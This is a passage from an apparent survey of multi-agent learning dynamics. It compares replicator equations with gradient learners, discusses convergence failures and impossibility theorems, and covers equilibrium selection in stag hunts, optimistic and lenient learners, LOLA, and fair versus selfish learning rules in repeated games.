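The evidence of chaos is weaker for the softmax gradient. Bernasconi and colleagues ran 50 simulations of rock-paper-scissors, each with ten nearby starting strategies, a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps. The ten strategies spread out until some were almost as far apart as two different pure actions. The researchers take this as a sign of chaos, but learners on neighbouring regular cycles also drift apart if they move at different speeds, and finite steps push them outwards too. The researchers did not measure whether the separation was exponential, which would distinguish chaos from either effect.

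### How common is failure to converge?

The examples so far are small games chosen because learners can fail to settle in them. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) generated two-player games at random. They gave each player 50 actions and drew the payoffs from a normal distribution, controlling how closely one player's gain matched the other's loss. The players chose actions using a softmax over decaying memories of past payoffs, as Sato and Crutchfield's learners did.

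Whether learning converged depended largely on how the players' payoffs were related and how long their memories were. Learning usually converged when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly, and usually ended in cycles or chaos when payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. Galla and Farmer mapped these outcomes by averaging over at least ten random games at each setting. They did not estimate the overall share of games in which learning fails, and such a figure would mean little without specifying the players' memory.

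Memory affects learning through the ratio α/β, where α is the rate of forgetting and β is how strongly the players respond to remembered payoffs. At a rest point, this ratio is the temperature of the softmax. Players with a high ratio settle easily, partly because they respond weakly to payoffs, but this weak response also means they may settle far from a Nash equilibrium. Players with a lower ratio would settle closer to one, but are less likely to settle at all.

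Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) calculated in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of settings in which learning reaches a stable point shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. In the 2016 preprint, learners whose interests were aligned did settle, but there were many points where they could do so.

*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that learning can be chaotic even with two players and two actions. Chaos cannot occur in continuous time, because the paths of the players' strategies lie in a two-dimensional square and cannot cross, but learners that update in discrete steps can jump over these paths.

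Random games are only a rough guide to real ones, which often have a structure that helps learners settle. In potential games, for example, any change that improves one learner's payoff also increases a function shared by all of them. Galla and Farmer's players also saw the expected payoff of every action at every step. On one chaotic path, an action's probability fell as low as 10⁻⁷² before a player used it again. An agent that learned only from actions it had tried would never have rediscovered it.

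### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's changes depend on its own payoffs and on current play, but not on the other players' payoffs. The replicator equation and ordinary gradient ascent are both uncoupled, while LOLA is not, because it uses the partner's payoffs.

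Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (*Nash, Conley, and Computation*, 2022) dropped the restriction to uncoupled rules. They used a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. A rule that converged to exactly this set would have to draw the whole space of strategies continuously onto the loop. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not, just as a rubber disc cannot shrink onto its rim without tearing. Under any continuous rule, therefore, either some starting points lead elsewhere or the players move away from some equilibrium.

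Such a loop of equilibria requires exact coincidences among the payoffs, so almost no game has one. Milionis and colleagues therefore also considered approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount by switching strategies. They found games with payoffs between 0 and 1 in which no rule converges, in their sense, to the set of approximate equilibria, even when that small amount is as large as about 0.09. This result still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it does not depend on exact coincidences.

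The theorem covers only deterministic rules without memory, in which the current strategies fully determine the next ones. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that one rule involving chance almost surely reaches an approximate equilibrium. They also showed that simple rules, in which each player responds only to its own payoffs and the last round of play, cannot guarantee that play settles at a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. But *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, with enough players, a simple rule leads play to a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

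Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that a rule converges in every game if it picks a Nash equilibrium and moves every player straight towards it. The topological theorem does not rule this out, because it requires the entire loop of equilibria to attract the players, not just one point on it. However, the players would first have to calculate an equilibrium, and computer scientists believe that no efficient method for this exists in general.

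Biggar and colleagues therefore suspect that the obstacle is computation. They conjecture that if a rule converged in every game and each of its steps were easy to compute, finding Nash equilibria would be easy too. They proved results of this kind for two families of rules, but the general conjecture is hard to settle because a rule might need exponentially many steps even if each one is easy.

These theorems limit both selection and optimisation, so they are not a reason to prefer either. They rule out a general guarantee that learners will settle, but learners may still settle in particular games. Settling is not a problem in hawk-dove or the donation game, for example.

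### Finite populations and noisy updates

The equations describe average behaviour, while an engineer usually sees a single training run. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) argue in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this difference matters in practice. The replicator equation assumes an infinite population and leaves out random exploration, noisy gradient estimates and the approximations neural networks make. The authors propose treating each agent's parameters as part of a noisy system and measuring stability in the runs themselves.

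How much noise matters depends on whether selection corrects it. In a single hawk-dove population, chance may push the share of hawks away from one half, but selection pushes it back. In rock-paper-scissors, nothing returns a population to its original orbit, so a finite population of imitators drifts from one orbit to another until one action disappears permanently. Rudd-Jones and colleagues note that finite populations can also jump between equilibria that are permanently stable under the replicator equation.

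Larger populations follow the equations more closely, which fits Wolfe and Plotkin's finding that outcomes were less mixed with 1,000 agents than with 10.

Noise also limits look-ahead steps. In the earlier game with payoffs xy and −xy, if every slope the agents calculate contains an independent random error with standard deviation s, look-ahead steps stop bringing the agents closer to the equilibrium at a typical distance of about 1.4s. A smaller step does not help, because it weakens the pull towards the equilibrium as much as it reduces the effect of the noise. To get closer, the agents need better estimates of their slopes or a trial step larger than the real one.

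### Where learned and evolutionary outcomes match

The table compares learners with the replicator equation in each setting. A match means that both behave the same way, including when neither converges.

| Setting | Replicator equation | Learners | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start near a strict equilibrium, small steps | Reaches it | Softmax gradient reaches it, more slowly | Yes |
| One strategy playing itself, near a fully mixed evolutionarily stable strategy | Reaches it | Softmax gradient reaches it | Yes |
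| Two separate learners in hawk-dove | One hawk and one dove if each has its own population; an even mixture if they share one | One hawk and one dove | Only with separate populations |
| Two learners in matching pennies, very small steps | Circles the equilibrium | Softmax gradient also circles it | Yes |
| Two learners in rock-paper-scissors, multiplicative weights with a step of 0.1 | Stays at a constant distance on average-preserving orbits | Spirals outwards, while average play approaches equilibrium | Only on average |
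| Zero-sum game, look-ahead steps with accurate slopes | Circles the equilibrium | Reach it | No |
| Three or more actions, fixed opponent, best reply rare at first | Best reply gains on every other action from the start | Softmax gradient may first favour a worse action | Only in the end |
| Strong forgetting or a high temperature | Depends on the game | Settle at a quantal response equilibrium | Only if the equation includes mutation |
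| Random game with many actions, unrelated payoffs and long memory | Usually cycles or chaos | Usually cycles or chaos | In kind, but individual paths are unpredictable |
| Small population or noisy updates | Gives the average path | Single runs can leave that path or lose a strategy | Only on average, and for a limited time |

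## Which equilibrium is learned when there are several?

When learners converge, there is often more than one equilibrium they could reach. The stag hunt, for example, has two strict equilibria, and under both the replicator equation and the softmax gradient, each attracts any learner that starts close enough to it. Because both are stable, which one the learners reach depends on where they start, how much they explore and how they update.

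### Basins of attraction

In the stag hunt used earlier, players who hunt stag together earn 4 each, a hare hunter earns 3, and a lone stag hunter earns 1. In a single population, stag hunting takes over only if more than two thirds of the players hunt stag at the start. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it.

With two separate learners, the basins depend on both starting strategies. Suppose agent 1 hunts stag with probability x and agent 2 with probability y. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of x²(1 − x) to y²(1 − y) stays constant, which determines the boundary between the basins. If agent 1 starts at 50%, for example, agent 2 has to start above 81% for the pair to reach joint stag. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) reports that, in a stag hunt with the same two-thirds threshold, joint stag attracts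 26.4% of all starting pairs and joint hare 73.6%.

The same calculation for the softmax gradient gives joint stag 29.8%. The difference is small, but it means the two processes can take the same agents to different equilibria. Suppose agent 1 starts at 25% stag and agent 2 at 92%. Agent 1 then gains by hunting stag more often, and agent 2 by hunting it less. Under the replicator equation, agent 2's stag probability initially falls by 0.65 percentage points for every point that agent 1's rises, and the pair ends at joint hare. Under the softmax gradient, it initially falls by only 0.25 points, because softmax learners change slowly when they choose one action almost all the time. This gives agent 1 time to become likely enough to hunt stag that agent 2 also gains by hunting it, and the pair ends at joint stag.

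### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists rank equilibria in two ways. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) defines both for games with two actions. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant, as joint stag is here, if every agent earns more there than at the other equilibrium.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where an agent loses more by switching alone. An agent loses 1 by leaving joint stag, since its payoff falls from 4 to 3, and 2 by leaving joint hare, since its payoff falls from 3 to 1. Joint hare is therefore risk-dominant. (If the two agents' losses differ, the comparison uses their product.) In a symmetric game, the risk-dominant action is also the one that earns more on average against a partner who chooses each action with equal probability. Hare earns 3 against such a partner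 and stag earns 2.5.

A designer can make a different equilibrium risk-dominant without changing the payoffs at either equilibrium. If a lone stag hunter earns L, stag hunting spreads whenever the share of agents hunting stag is above (3 − L)/(4 − L). Raising L from 1 to 2.5 lowers that threshold from 67% to 33%, so joint stag becomes risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. The higher payment makes agents far more likely to coordinate on stag, although none of them receives it once they coordinate.

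Exploration also favours the risk-dominant equilibrium. When two Q-learners follow the selection-mutation equation at a temperature of 1, this stag hunt has only one rest point, where each agent hunts stag about 20% of the time. Even learners that start at 99% stag end up there. If the designer then lowers the temperature slowly, as is common in practice, the rest point moves steadily towards joint hare, and the learners move with it despite having started near joint stag.

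*DICE* (2026) proposes using entropy regularisation, which similarly rewards randomness, to determine which equilibrium a group of language-model agents learns. This can make the outcome more predictable, but in this stag hunt that outcome is the worse equilibrium.

### Rare mistakes

In log-linear learning, agents choose almost perfectly but occasionally make mistakes. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (2018) sets out the procedure:

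1. Pick one agent at random.
2. Let all the others repeat their last action.
3. Let the chosen agent draw a new action from a softmax of its payoffs against those actions.

At a low temperature, the agent nearly always picks its best reply, and the more a mistake would reduce its payoff, the less likely the agent is to make it. Garrido-Merchán calculated how two such agents divide their time in the stag hunt over the long run.

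| Temperature | Time at joint stag | Time at joint hare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

As mistakes become rarer, the agents spend nearly all their time at joint hare, although joint stag gives them a higher payoff. They leave joint stag only if one agent makes a mistake that lowers its own payoff by 1, which makes hare the other's best reply. Leaving joint hare requires a mistake that lowers the agent's payoff by 2. At a temperature of 0.1, the mistake with the smaller loss is about 22,000 times as likely.

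The stag hunt is a potential game, so the proportion of time spent at each combination of actions can be calculated exactly. Its potential Φ is 0 when both agents hunt hare, −1 when both hunt stag and −2 when they choose different actions. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives a theorem by Peyton Young that the time spent at each combination is proportional to exp(Φ/τ), where τ is the temperature.

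A combination is stochastically stable if the share of time agents spend playing it stays above zero as the noise vanishes. Kandori, Mailath and Rob applied this idea to coordination games in 1993, using a population whose members usually play a best reply but occasionally change action at random. Young published a related model the same year, in which agents reply to a sample of recent play. With two actions, both models select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

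Which equilibrium a population learns depends on how many mistakes it takes to cross the threshold. In a stag hunt with 100 agents, 34 mistakes are enough to turn an all-stag population towards hare, but it takes 67 to turn an all-hare population towards stag.

The rule is less reliable when there are three or more strategies. *Stochastic stability in spatial games* shows that a strategy can then be risk-dominant against each of the others separately and still not be stochastically stable.

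*Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) notes that learning automata, simple reinforcement learners that become more likely to repeat rewarded actions and occasionally act at random, can also end at the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt.

### How long the prediction takes to come true

The main objection to stochastic stability is that agents may take far too long to reach the equilibrium it predicts. At a temperature of 0.1, two log-linear learners that start at joint stag need about 44,000 revisions on average to reach joint hare. At 0.05, they need nearly a billion. The prediction is most precise when mistakes are rarest, but that is also when agents take longest to leave the equilibrium where they started.

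Large populations make the problem much worse. If each revision has a 1% chance of being a mistake, the chance of 34 mistakes in a row is 10⁻⁶⁸. The mistakes do not have to be consecutive, but they have to build up faster than the agents correct them. For any training run of realistic length, the basins of attraction are therefore a better guide to which equilibrium is learned than the long-run distribution.

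The wait for the stochastically stable equilibrium can be short if agents meet only their neighbours, as Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose the agents stand in a ring and each plays the stag hunt with the agents on either side. An agent with one stag-hunting and one hare-hunting neighbour averages 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so it switches to hare. Its neighbour on the far side then faces the same choice. A single mistake can therefore spread hare hunting around the whole ring, if a neighbour revises its choice before the agent that made the mistake corrects it. So whether stochastic stability matters depends partly on which agents meet.

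### Learners that seek or avoid risk

The results so far assume that agents care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced the average with

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)],

where R is the agent's uncertain payoff and E stands for the average. A positive λ gives more weight to good outcomes and a negative λ to bad ones. As λ approaches 0, the formula returns to the ordinary average. In the stag hunt, hare is a certain 3, so only the value of stag changes. Their formula for the threshold gives:

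| λ | Attitude to risk | Share above which stag spreads |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids it | 91% |
| 0 | Neutral | 67% |
| 0.48 | Seeks it mildly | 50% |
| 1 | Seeks it | 33% |

In a large population that plays best replies with rare mistakes, joint stag becomes the stochastically stable outcome once the threshold falls below 50%, because leaving joint stag then takes more mistakes than leaving joint hare. Mohammadi and colleagues proved more generally that strongly risk-seeking learners select the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while strongly risk-averse learners select the one with the best worst-case payoff.

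*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports the same trade-off in a multi-step stag hunt. Strongly risk-averse learners settled on hare, with a team return near 20, while less risk-averse learners reached stag, with a return near 60. With a less reliable partner, however, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply and the hare hunters' hardly changed. Avoiding risk is therefore sensible if the agents will later work with unfamiliar partners.

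### A team game where averaging misleads

Agents can miss the best equilibrium even when they always receive the same reward. In a game that Garrido-Merchán works through, two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Play B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Play C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Joint A, joint B and joint C are all equilibria, and a single controller choosing for both agents would pick joint A. But if each agent learns separately while its partner is still exploring and plays each action a third of the time, A averages −3.33, B averages −4.67 and C averages 1.33. Both agents therefore learn to prefer C. C's average reward rises as the other agent plays C more often, so they settle on joint C and get 4 each instead of the 10 each from joint A.

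Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The agent judges an action by its average payoff over many partner behaviours, most of which the partner will later abandon. If the partner splits its remaining play equally between B and C, A is the best choice only when the partner plays A more than 55% of the time.

The failure resembles risk dominance in that an action suffers because the partner might not match it. But rare mistakes would not cause the failure here. When agents share a payoff, that payoff is the game's potential function, so log-linear learners spend most of their time at the best outcome. Even at a temperature of 1, they would spend 98% of their time at joint A. These learners reply to the partner's current action, so they can tell that A is the right reply when the partner plays A, whereas an agent that averages over all of the partner's past behaviour cannot. More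 exploration therefore affects the two kinds of learner differently.

### Optimism and leniency

Several methods make an agent judge an action more by what it can achieve with a cooperative partner:

- An optimistic learner keeps the best payoff it has seen from each action and ignores lower ones.
- A hysteretic learner raises its estimates quickly after good outcomes and lowers them slowly after bad ones.
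- A lenient learner discards some of the worst outcomes before averaging.

The table shows how each learner would value the three actions while its partner explores by trying all its actions equally often. The lenient learner ignores the worst of each action's three outcomes, and the hysteretic learner lowers its estimates ten times more slowly than it raises them.

| Action | Ordinary average | Lenient | Hysteretic | Optimistic |
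|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.33 | 5.00 | 6.67 | 10 |
| B | −4.67 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 6 |
| C | 1.33 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 4 |

All three methods rank A highest, so both agents play it more, and soon the ordinary average is also highest for A. The hysteretic learner, however, still ranks C highest if it lowers its estimates at more than 30% of the speed at which it raises them.

Optimistic learners overvalue actions when bad outcomes are caused by chance rather than the partner. Suppose a fourth action gave a reward of 12 or −12 based on a coin toss, whatever the partner did. Its average reward would be zero, but an optimistic learner would value it at 12 and choose it over A. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism to guide exploration. It trains separate neural networks that learn from high returns and ignore low ones. The agents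 use these networks to decide which actions to try more often.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most optimistic methods began as rules of thumb. They derive a policy gradient for optimistic agents from the same exponential formula that Mohammadi and colleagues use, with λ above zero. In the team game, a λ of only 0.1 is enough to rank A above C while the partner explores evenly. On cooperative benchmarks, their agents coordinated more reliably than risk-neutral learners and earlier optimistic methods did. Their practical algorithm relies on an equation that holds only when actions have predictable effects on the environment, which again suggests that optimism suits tasks with little randomness.

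### 200,000 learners

Bouteiller and colleagues ran their simulations of 200,000 softmax learners on the stag hunt and hawk-dove as well as on rock-paper-scissors. At every step, each agent took one exact gradient step against a random partner. Some populations used the ordinary policy gradient and others used LOLA, which also anticipates how the partner will learn. All the agents began by choosing almost at random.

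| Game | Replicator equation | Policy gradient | LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | All hare, if the start is below the threshold | All hare | All stag |
| Hawk-dove | Average settles at the equilibrium mixture | Mostly near-certain hawks and doves, with the average at the mixture | The same, but the average settles later |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Circles the equal mixture | Three groups of near-certain players, whose sizes cycle | Everyone plays the equal mixture |

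In their stag hunt, a hare hunter earns 1, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and two players who hunt stag together earn s each. Under the replicator equation, stag hunting therefore spreads if the share of stag hunters is above 1/s. With s = 1.8 the threshold is 56%, so a population that starts with around 50% stag hunters should move to hare, as the policy gradient population in the table did.

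LOLA changes the outcome in the stag hunt, although it doesn't in the one-round donation game, because an agent that hunts stag more often gives its partner a reason to do the same. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3 and 1, and two agents directly adjust their probabilities of hunting stag, both starting at 50%. The ordinary gradient is −0.5, which moves them away from stag. LOLA's extra terms add 3η, where η is the partner's learning rate, so the agents move towards stag if η is above one sixth.

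Bouteiller and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of learner in one population. With s = 1.8, the whole population learned to play stag only if more than 86% of it used LOLA. The required share fell as s rose and reached zero at s = 2, where the threshold for stag is 50% and stag is no longer the riskier choice.

In hawk-dove, the replicator equation correctly predicts the overall share of hawk play, but it does not predict whether individuals mix or specialise. Most individuals specialised, although some had not settled after 10,000 steps. A single LOLA strategy trained against itself learned to play hawk 70% of the time, which is not an equilibrium, yet LOLA agents in a mixed population were no more likely than the others to become hawks.

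The replicator equation predicted the average behaviour of the policy gradient populations well, although it failed for LOLA in the stag hunt. But according to the researchers, the averages were close to equilibrium because agents were paired at random. If the same two agents had always met in hawk-dove, each pair would have become one hawk and one dove, and the population would have averaged 50% hawk whatever the cost of fighting.

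### Steering neural-network learners

Work on larger learners has begun to measure which equilibrium they reach, not just whether they converge. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) studied a method that accounts for future learning, as LOLA does, but over several updates and for both the agent and its partner. They first tested it in a small stag hunt, from 441 starting points on an even grid. Ordinary policy gradient reached joint stag from 27.0% of these points, and the new method from 42.6%.

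A test with 100 random seeds separated the two parts of the method. Anticipating only the agent's own learning gave 27%, the same as the ordinary gradient, while anticipating only the partner's learning gave 42%, the same as the complete method. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the ordinary gradient led to cooperation in 8% of runs, and the complete method did so in 37%.

An agent that keeps anticipating its partner may settle slightly away from the game's true equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore proved that anticipation can be phased out once the agents are inside the right basin of attraction, after which the ordinary gradient takes them to the equilibrium. In the stag hunt, phasing it out did not measurably change how often the agents succeeded.

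The results with neural networks were much weaker. In a cooking game that requires two agents to coordinate, learners that anticipated only their partner's updates had the highest average return, 4.77 compared with 3.10 for the standard method. But most of that average came from one of their 25 runs, which scored 117, while the other 24 averaged about 0.1. The median was zero for every method. None of the 25 runs succeeded when the full method was phased out at a fixed time.

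Whether agents reach joint stag in a stag hunt also depends on the chosen payoffs. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) reports that three learning algorithms reached joint stag in all 30 runs, while others did so inconsistently. Each agent received 5 when both hunted stag and 2 when both hunted hare. When their choices differed, the hare hunter received 3 and the stag hunter 0. An agent that switches alone loses 2 at either equilibrium, so neither is risk-dominant, and stag spreads from any starting share above 50%. Joint stag is considerably easier to reach in this game than in one where hare is the safer choice.

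## Does selfish learning survive competition between learning rules?

In the simulations described so far, every agent kept the learning rule it started with. If agents can change rules, or copy the rules of others who do well, then the rules compete, and a rule spreads when the agents that use it earn high payoffs. Selfish learning wins this competition in the earlier example of a one-round donation game. In repeated games it often loses, even though its objective is the same payoff that decides which rules spread, because an agent's objective also affects what its partner learns.

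### A learner that balances the total against the gap

McAvoy and colleagues set selfish learning against a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. Both kinds of learner use memory-one strategies. They try out altered strategies, changing each cooperation probability by at most 0.1, and keep those that do better on their own objective.

A fair learner picks one of two objectives at each step:

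- with probability ω, it accepts the new strategy only if the pair's total payoff rises;
- otherwise, it accepts the new strategy only if the gap between the two payoffs shrinks.

The probability depends on the current payoffs π₁ and π₂:

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)²/(2σ²)),

where σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, ω is 100% when the payoffs are equal, 61% when they differ by 0.1 and only 1% when they differ by 0.3. The learner therefore tries to raise the total while the payoffs are close, and turns to reducing inequality when they are not.

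In simulations of the repeated donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, 100,000 pairs of learners started from random strategies. When both learners were selfish, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and nearly all the others in mutual defection. When one of the two was a fair learner, more than 99% of pairs reached an outcome that was both efficient and equal.

### Drawing a selfish partner out of defection

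A fair learner can lead a pair out of mutual defection even when both agents start by always defecting, a state that two selfish learners never leave. The process is easiest to follow with reactive strategies, where p is the fair learner's chance of cooperating after the partner cooperates and q is its chance after the partner defects. The table gives a worked example.

| Stage | p | q | Partner cooperates | Fair learner's payoff | Partner's payoff | ω |
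|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Fair learner starts to cooperate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0% | −0.10 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Many steps later | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0% | −0.04 | 0.08 | 49% |
| Partner starts to cooperate | 0.70 | 0.04 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 98% |

At first the payoffs are equal, so the fair learner's updates depend only on the total payoff. Each time it cooperates, it loses 1 and its partner gains 2, which raises the total by 1, so it accepts a higher q. Its payoff then falls below its partner's, and it lowers q again. It ends up cooperating in a few per cent of rounds, which slightly reduces its own payoff.

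Meanwhile p can drift, because the partner never cooperates and p therefore affects neither payoff. Whenever the fair learner accepts a change in q, it also takes on the value of p that comes with it. Eventually p − q exceeds c/b, which is one half here. The selfish partner then earns more by cooperating, and when it does, the fair learner's payoff rises too. The payoff gap almost closes, so the fair learner goes back to raising the total payoff, and cooperation grows.

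Both objectives are necessary. McAvoy and colleagues paired selfish learners with three simpler rules:

- A learner that valued only fairness reached equal but low payoffs. At mutual defection the payoffs are already equal, so it has no reason to change.
- A learner that valued only the total usually cooperated whatever its partner did, and the selfish partner exploited it.
- A learner that combined fairness with its own payoff did about as badly as a selfish one, since neither objective favours taking the first step away from mutual defection.

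Opponent shaping also changes what a partner learns, but it requires knowing how the partner updates its strategy. A fair learner only needs to assess its own and its partner's payoffs to judge whether a change would raise their total or narrow the gap between them.

### How long the agents learn before selection acts

To see which rule spreads, McAvoy and colleagues treated the two rules as strategies in a larger game. A rule's payoff is what its user earns on average after a given number of learning steps. The shares of the two rules then follow the replicator equation.

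With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning spreads from any starting mixture, because the fair learner has lost payoff by cooperating early and its partner has not yet responded. With somewhat more steps, either rule can persist once it is common. After about 60 steps, the fair rule takes over even if only one agent in a thousand uses it at first.

The fair rule wins even though a selfish learner never earns less on average than the fair learner it is paired with. Selection depends on how much an agent earns relative to the whole population, not just its partner. In a population of selfish learners, nearly all are paired with each other and average little more than 0.06 a round in the long run. A rare fair learner and its selfish partner each earn nearly 1, but few selfish learners have a fair partner.

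This advantage shrinks as the fair rule spreads, because selfish learners are more often paired with fair ones. If both learners earned exactly 1 in every pair containing a fair learner, and learners in selfish pairs averaged 0.06 each, fair learners would out-earn selfish ones by 0.94 times the share of selfish learners. The advantage would be 0.47 when half the population is selfish and 0.009 when 1% is. The last selfish learners would therefore disappear very slowly, and if fair learning also reduced a learner's payoff slightly, that could be enough to keep them from disappearing.

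Counting payoffs only at the end of the learning period also helps the fair rule. If fitness depended on everything an agent earned while learning, the early losses would count and the switch would come later. The researchers also tuned σ for each game, choosing the value that gave the fair learner its highest payoff against a selfish learner, although a single value of 0.25 gave similar results in all their main examples.

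The contest also takes place in stable pairs, where selfish learners do especially badly. When selfish learners keep changing partners, they can learn to cooperate without help, as in the simulations of brief encounters described earlier. A fair learner would then have much less of an advantage over them. Beating selfish learning also does not establish that the fair rule could resist every other learning rule.

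### Where selfish learning persists

The table shows how often pairs reached an efficient outcome, and how often they reached an equal one, in some of the other games McAvoy and colleagues simulated. The final column gives the result of competition between learning rules after a long period of learning.

| Game | Efficient, two selfish | Efficient, one fair | Equal, two selfish | Equal, one fair | Which rule spreads |
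|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | 6% | >99% | >99% | >99% | Fair |
| Prisoner's dilemma where taking turns is worse than mutual defection | 3% | 20% | >99% | >99% | Fair |
| Stag hunt, milder version | 63% | 90% | >99% | >99% | Fair |
| Stag hunt, harsher version | 38% | 60% | >99% | >99% | Fair |
| Snowdrift, mutual cooperation best | 25% | 98% | 27% | >99% | Fair |
| Snowdrift, taking turns best | >99% | >99% | 22% | >99% | Nearly neutral |
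| Hero game | >99% | >99% | 32% | >99% | Nearly neutral |

In the hero game, two agents that both choose the first action earn 1 each. If one switches to the second action, it earns 2 and the other earns 3. If both switch, they earn nothing. Two selfish learners often settle into fixed roles, with one earning 3 and the other 2. A fair learner leads the pair to take turns, so each earns 2.5 on average. The pair's average payoff is 2.5 either way, and the replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so the fair rule has no advantage in the long run. It is at a disadvantage when agents have little time to learn, because it takes longer to settle.

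In the snowdrift game, as in hawk-dove, each agent would rather cooperate than have both defect, but would prefer to defect while the other cooperates. In the version where taking turns is best, a lone cooperator earns 0 and its partner 9, while mutual cooperation gives each agent 3. Selfish pairs usually earn the full 9 between them but divide it unequally. Pairs with a fair learner occasionally settle on mutual cooperation, which is equal but yields a total of only 6.

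Selection in this model therefore favours the fair rule in games where selfish pairs lose some of the available payoff, and is nearly neutral in games where they only divide the payoff unequally.

### When noisier learning pays

The objective is only one part of a learning rule. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, kept every learner selfish and let selection act on how accurately it responds to payoffs. In their model, an agent compares its current payoff π with the payoff π′ that its other action would have earned, and switches with probability

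1/(1 + exp(−β(π′ − π))).

A learner with β = 0 switches half the time regardless of the payoffs, while one with a very large β switches only when doing so increases its payoff. Learners with a higher average payoff have more offspring, which inherit β with small mutations.

In prisoner's dilemmas, β often kept rising, as one would expect if better optimisers earn more. In many snowdrift games, β stopped rising at a finite value. Suppose that in a snowdrift game, a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.5 and the cooperator earns 0.1, while two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A noisy learner with β = 2 plays against an accurate one with β = 16.

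If the noisy learner is the one cooperating, switching lowers its payoff by only 0.1, so it switches 45% of the time when it gets the chance. Both agents then defect, and if the accurate learner gets the next chance to switch, it cooperates with probability 83%. The noisy learner now earns 1.5. Switching back would lower its payoff by 0.5, so it does so only 27% of the time. The noisy learner spends more time in the better role because it is more likely than the accurate learner to leave the worse one, even though leaving initially lowers its payoff.

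In some stag hunts, the population split into groups with different values of β. These results show that the best optimiser does not always win, even among selfish learners and even when accurate learning carries no penalty.

### Do people learn selfishly?

McAvoy and colleagues looked for fair learning in people by reanalysing an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues. Students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for money against a computer program, without knowing it was a program. Some faced a strongly extortionate strategy, which always takes the larger share of any gains from cooperation, and others faced a strongly generous one, which accepts the larger share of any losses. The table shows the long-run payoffs in cents per round, calculated from the two programs' cooperation probabilities.

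| Program | Student always cooperates: student, program | Student always defects: student, program |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate | 19, 37 | 10, 10 |
| Generous | 30, 30 | 22, 7 |

A student who cares only about money should cooperate with both programs, and gains slightly more from cooperating with the extortionate one. A student who also dislikes inequality should cooperate fully only with the generous program.

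Students cooperated about 31% of the time in the first three rounds. In the last three, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one. In simulations, fair learners also failed to cooperate fully with the extortionate program.

The result is good evidence against a simple selfish learner, but weaker evidence for this particular fair rule. Each of these two groups had only 16 students, and a selfish student might also refuse to cooperate in the hope that a stubborn human opponent would eventually give in. The difference between the programs disappeared when researchers told people in advance that they were playing a computer, but this fits both explanations, since bargaining with a fixed program is also pointless.

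### When preferences that differ from fitness can survive

Economists have asked a similar question about preferences since the 1990s. In the indirect evolutionary approach, agents choose actions to satisfy their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (2026) traces the formal version to Güth and Yaari in 1992. Much of the early research concerned whether agents can observe each other's preferences.

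For example, in the one-round donation game, the guilty agents described earlier, with a guilt weight of 0.4, prefer to cooperate if their partner cooperates with a probability above 83%. Suppose a share x of the population is guilty, the rest are selfish, and guilty agents cooperate whenever that is an equilibrium between them.

| | Average payoff if types are visible | Average payoff if types are hidden and guilty agents cooperate |
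|---|---|---|
| Guilty | x | 2x − 1 |
| Selfish | 0 | 2x |

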